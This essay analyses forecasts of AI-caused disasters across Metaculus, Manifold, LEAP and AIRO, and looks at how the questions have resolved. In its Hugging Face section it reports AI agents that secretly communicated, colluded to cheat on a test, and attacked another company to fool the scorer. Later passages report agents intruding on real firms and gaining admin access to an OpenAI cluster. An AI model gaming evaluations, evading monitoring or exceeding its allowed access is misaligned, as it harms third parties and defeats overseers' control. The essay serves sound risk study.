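| Eterevsky's market, extended by a year (October 2025) | $1 billion, with deaths at $10 million each | 77% | 21% |
| Metaculus, higher question (autumn 2025) | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% | 8% |
| LEAP superforecasters (May and June 2026) | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 18% | 3% |
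| LEAP experts (May and June 2026) | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 16% | 3% |

The dollar threshold could explain much of the gap between LEAP and the lower-threshold Metaculus question. A $5 billion outage in which nobody died would count on Metaculus but would fall far short of LEAP's $100 billion threshold. For this to explain the whole gap, at least 62 of the 80 percentage points in the Metaculus forecast would have to come from disasters that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill fewer than 50 people. That is possible, but it would mean that Metaculus forecasters are mainly predicting expensive failures with few deaths.

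This explanation doesn't work for the higher question. LEAP's thresholds are a twentieth of the deaths and about half the damage, so any disaster that counts for the higher question would also count for LEAP. LEAP's figure should therefore be at least as high as Metaculus's 40%, but it is less than half that. Adjusting the 40% for an uneventful year lowers it to 34%, which is still about twice LEAP's figure.

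The attribution rules make the disagreement worse. Besides cyberattacks and infrastructure errors, LEAP's forecasters had in mind military systems and, to a lesser extent, transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The 2032 pair's exclusions for intent and negligence would rule out many of these, so fewer events should qualify on Metaculus than in LEAP, and the Metaculus forecast should be lower. Metaculus forecasters may have answered from the title and ignored the exclusions, but that would only make their question about as broad as LEAP's, which wouldn't explain a forecast twice as high for a larger disaster.

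The forecasts may also differ because of who made them and how each group reached its answer. Anyone can answer a Metaculus question, and people who expect AI to go badly wrong may be more likely to seek out questions about AI disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute chose whom to ask. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* distinguishes Metaculus's community prediction from the forecasts of its professional forecasters, who have done better. But LEAP's superforecasters gave a higher probability than its experts, so a good forecasting record doesn't by itself lead people to give low probabilities.

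Comparing the groups on an outcome with no dollar threshold can help show whether the difference lies in the people. In early 2025, the community predictions in Metaculus' Ragnarök series implied about a 13% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity this century (a 33% chance of any such catastrophe, times a 40% chance that AI is the cause). The median LEAP expert gave 5% by 2100. The Metaculus figure is again more than twice as high, which suggests that its forecasters are more pessimistic. But the same Samotsvety forecaster who quoted the higher question at 25% also quoted Metaculus at 5% for this outcome, which would remove the difference. I would not be surprised if Metaculus forecasters were more pessimistic, or if the two groups agreed.

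Only 41 people contributed to the 40% forecast, which adds to the uncertainty, but a small number of forecasters alone would be as likely to push the forecast down as up.

Some experts have given higher figures than LEAP's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They gave one of those risks, dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development, a 21.5% chance, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). That is higher than LEAP's 16% to 18% for all AI-driven events, which has the same dollar threshold and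 a later deadline.

The 18 risks overlap, so adding their probabilities would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks overlapped completely, that chance might be little more than 21.5%. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The study is a poor guide to single disasters, because the experts could also count "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" and because some of the risks, such as inequality and unemployment, cause harm gradually. Still, it suggests that experts who consider risks one at a time may give much higher figures than experts who give one probability for 2050 and then divide it up by date.

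### Forecasts by AI models

AI models now make these forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. Each week, the models search the web for evidence and give a short rationale with each probability, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

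On 10 September 2026, AIRO's forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts put the probability by 2050 at 2%. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

These outcomes are far larger than those in the 2032 pair, but the timing matters for the hazard calculation. If the hazard stayed at its rate for the first 12 months, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 0.04%. AIRO's figure is about eleven times that, which implies that the hazard rises steeply. Accidents that kill 100 people may not follow the same curve, since they don't need such powerful AI.

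AIRO also includes forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves. When each model assumed faster progress over the next six months (the 75th percentile of its own forecast), its probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. If faster progress raised the hazard for the lower Metaculus question by the same factor, the 74% for December 2026 would become about 85%. Nobody has shown that the factor applies to smaller disasters, but the calculation shows that a fairly modest change in the perceived danger could more than offset the effect of a whole year without an incident.

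Some of AIRO's other questions concern smaller harms, closer to those in the 2032 pair. One has a threshold of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and the dollar figure is close to that of the higher question in the pair. But AIRO adds up the harm from many incidents, so its forecasts don't show how likely a single disaster is. For example, victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and if AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert expects $31 billion in 2026, $50 billion in 2028 and $70 billion in 2031. On that path, total losses would pass $220 billion in about five years, even if no single attack cost more than a small fraction of that.

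## How the questions have resolved so far

Both cyberattack questions with 2024 deadlines resolved No. The question by dschwarz and will_aldred, on an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, had 84 forecasters and a final community prediction of 0.5%. It closed on 31 December 2024 and resolved on 15 January 2025. The question on a major attack using large language models had 132 forecasters and a final community prediction of 0.4%. Metaculus closed and resolved it on 31 December 2024.

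A smaller Metaculus question, with 16 forecasters, asked whether a robot or AI would injure a human being "in the coming months" or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It also resolved No. Read literally, the question would have resolved Yes after a single factory accident, so the administrators presumably applied a narrower test. The result is therefore not evidence that AI hurt nobody in those months.

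### How little a No proves

A 0.5% forecast on a question that resolves No has a Brier score of 0.005², or 0.000025, and the 0.4% forecast has a score of 0.000016. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, so both scores are excellent. But any low forecast would have scored well. A 5% forecast would have scored 0.0025, which is a hundred times worse than the 0.5% forecast's score and still very good.

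The ratio of the probabilities two forecasters gave to what happened measures how strongly the outcome favours one over the other. If one forecaster gave 0.5% and the other 5%, a No favours the lower forecast by 0.995 / 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. If they had given the same forecasts on both cyberattack questions, and the questions were independent, the two results together would favour the lower forecast by only 1.10 to 1. It would take about 65 such questions, all resolving No, to reach 20 to 1. A single Yes would favour the 5% forecast by 10 to 1, enough to cancel about 50 Noes.

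The final forecasts of 0.5% and 0.4% are also an easy test, because almost no time remained for an attack. The community predictions from two days after each question opened would be a better measure of foresight. Metaculus bases one of its scores on the forecast at that time, when forecasters had to look 19 months ahead on the infrastructure question and 15 months ahead on the other.

The deadlines also mattered. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a campaign of cyberattacks run largely by AI. Claims Journal's *News for February 2026* (2026) carried a headline about a hacker who used Anthropic's Claude model to steal sensitive Mexican data. With a later deadline, either case could have started an argument about whether the attack was "major". Metaculus was right to resolve the question No, but attacks of roughly the kind it described came less than a year after its deadline.

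### Why a Yes can come early and a No can't

A disaster in March 2027 could resolve the lower question of the 2032 pair as Yes within weeks, but the question can't resolve No until the end of 2031, because a qualifying event could still happen on the last day. Until then, even years without such an event can't show that the 80% forecast favored the wrong outcome.

Both questions were still open in autumn 2025, so no event in the four years after CharlesD's draft had led an administrator to resolve either of them Yes.

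A track record compiled before the deadlines have passed overrepresents events that came early, because questions about later events are still open. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked at 41 questions that asked for the date of some development in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected, and five of those six before the community's 25th percentile. Given this bias, those results are only weak evidence that forecasters consistently underestimate AI. The post tried to correct for the bias by including the unresolved questions. Of four questions that the community had given a 25% to 50% chance of resolving by then, one had resolved, which is about what those forecasts implied.

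The same effect will apply to questions about disasters. In 2029, any questions with a 2032 deadline that have already resolved will have resolved Yes, unless Metaculus voided them. At present, the bias is toward No. The cyberattack questions have resolved because their deadlines were short, and short deadlines make a No more likely.

The lower question will be much more informative than the two cyberattack questions when it resolves. An 80% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 if the answer is Yes and 0.64 if it is No. If one forecaster is at 80% and another is at 20%, either answer will favour one of them by 4 to 1. Before the question resolves, each year without a qualifying disaster provides weaker evidence. If one person puts the annual chance of such a disaster at 23% and another puts it at 3%, a year without one favours the second person by about 1.26 to 1. That is more than both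 cyberattack results provide together in the comparison above.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case so far of AI agents causing trouble without being told to is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, about a third of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, which the test was meant to prevent, and began helping one another cheat. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find information that would help them fool the scoring system. They ran code on dozens of servers and took full control of one.

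Hugging Face's security team had to mount an emergency response, but the attack did no major damage to the company's systems or its customers. By that account, the damage was far less than $1 billion, and nobody died.

The incident fits the 2032 pair of questions better in its cause than in its damage. The agents behaved unexpectedly. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, twelve days after the agents began to communicate and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI had told the agents to break into test programs, but not to attack another company.

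Negligence is the harder condition. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This closely resembles the monitoring failure that disqualifies an event under the pair's rule, as reported in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*. In an earlier suit, a public interest law group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That argument is about who is responsible for the harm, and it could succeed without showing that anyone expected the agents to act as they did.

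If the same attack had cost $1 billion, a victory for California would have been a good reason to resolve the Metaculus question No, and forecasters who had predicted a disaster would have benefited from an OpenAI win. An administrator might not want to wait for the verdict, since a case about an event in 2031 could easily run past the deadline. A verdict also might not establish the cost. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to make OpenAI change its business practices, which doesn't require a court to calculate the damage.

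The damage would look different if the agents had copied OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are among a company's most valuable assets. In September 2026, the 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…* put the chance of such a confirmation at 7%.

Other agents have acted without authorization and done little harm. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, which they used to share answers to their tasks. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of its own test. 80,000 Hours says the wiki incident and attacks on a gym booking site and an Australian government healthcare site caused no significant damage, but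 warns that a similar swarm might do far more harm to a bank or a hospital. The record supports the claim that damage has been small, but it is little evidence about what a swarm could do to a bank or a hospital, because the agents at Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test and had no reason to destroy anything.

### Other events near the thresholds

An AI error has already preceded a loss far above $1 billion, but the loss was in share prices. The AI-written background to Manifold's market on a $100 million loss of control cites a single false chatbot answer that erased $100 billion in shareholder value within hours. This was apparently Google's Bard in February 2023. The answer was a malfunction in the ordinary sense, and nobody told the chatbot to give it, so only the exclusion of share-price losses keeps it out of the 2032 pair. The lower question was still open in autumn 2025 even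 though this loss was a hundred times its threshold, which suggests that the exclusion works in practice.

Direct losses have been much smaller. In February 2026 the blockchain lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million after Claude Opus 4.6 helped write faulty code for its price feed. The code valued one cryptocurrency token far too low, which set off mass forced sales of borrowers' collateral. The figure comes from OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor that does not represent the OECD's official views. The loss would have to be about 560 times larger to meet the lower threshold. Even then, an administrator would have to decide whether the people who deployed the code had been negligent.

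A fatal accident in 2023 raises the same problem. A trader on Manifold mentioned a warehouse robot that had crushed a man, and the market's creator replied that, according to some reports, its sensors had mistaken him for a box. The creator added that somebody had probably also done something wrong. The accident killed one person, while the lower threshold is 100 deaths, and the human mistake might have disqualified it even if it had killed enough people.

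A rise in AI incidents doesn't necessarily make a billion-dollar incident more likely. According to the background to Manifold's loss-of-control market, there were 149 documented AI safety incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, a 56% rise. The background also cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which the average damage exceeded $4.4 million per event. At that average, about 227 incidents would add up to $1 billion, but the 2032 pair is about a single event. A forecaster needs to know how often a single loss reaches hundreds of times the average, which can't be worked out from the incident count or the average.

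### The Manifold markets

Several Manifold markets had deadlines in 2025 and 2026. The latest known prices all predate those deadlines, so they show what traders expected, not how the creators resolved the markets. The last column shows how each market's criteria apply to the events above.

| Market | Deadline | Last known price | Closest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or 100 lives (Eterevsky) | End of 2025 | 8%, October 2025 | None close in size |
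| Same market, next date | End of 2026 | 25%, October 2025 | Hugging Face: too little damage |
| First real AI safety incident | End of 2025 | 40%, October 2025 | Depends on one journalist's verdict |
| Serious incident from a misaligned agent | End of 2025 | 38%, during 2025 | Hugging Face came too late |
| Warning shot (Gao) | 20 October 2026 | 18%, December 2025 | Hugging Face: one lab clearly reacted |
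| Serious damage to a major company | End of 2026 | 21%, April 2026 | Intrusion into OpenAI: extent of damage unclear |
| Loss of control costing over $100 million | End of 2026 | 25%, May 2026 | Hugging Face: too little damage |

Oleg Eterevsky's criteria give an AI-led cyberattack that causes a significant outage or leak as an example of what could qualify. The Hugging Face attack is similar, but it hasn't caused the required $1 billion in damage. With low damage and an obvious cause, it doesn't seem borderline enough for an N/A resolution, so the 2026 question should resolve No if nothing larger happens in December.

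Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* took its title from one of Rob Toews's predictions for 2025 in Forbes. Toews expected an AI to do something like copying itself to another server or hiding its abilities, probably without harming anyone. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's later decision, and one trader said they would have bet the price down to 20% under stricter criteria. The AI agents of 2026 fit the spirit of the prediction well, but the prediction was for 2025.

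Leo Gao's market is the hardest to judge because it depends on how AI companies responded. By late August 2026 OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold, a strong sign of a sharp change at one organisation. The market requires such a change at two or more of six listed organisations. The list includes Google, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft but omits Anthropic, so the call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development doesn't count. Google and more than 100 other companies signed an industry pledge, but it was non-binding and concerned defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. On this evidence, No fits the Manifold criteria better. However, Gao reserved the right to resolve ambiguous cases in the spirit of the question, and someone who gave more weight to OpenAI's response could disagree.

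Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* requires a company worth over $10 billion to suffer damage from an agent that its own staff activated. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents in a separate test gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI and the agents fit the description, so whether this incident counts depends on whether the intrusion did serious damage.

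The $100 million loss-of-control market runs until 31 December 2026, and an incident must be public by then to count. One trader found it hard to imagine an AI doing that much damage without enough autonomy to establish itself permanently on unsecured servers. The agents at Hugging Face showed considerable autonomy but did little damage, so autonomy alone isn't enough for a Yes. If the risk is constant and no incident qualifies before early December, the probability should fall from 25% in May to about 3% by then.
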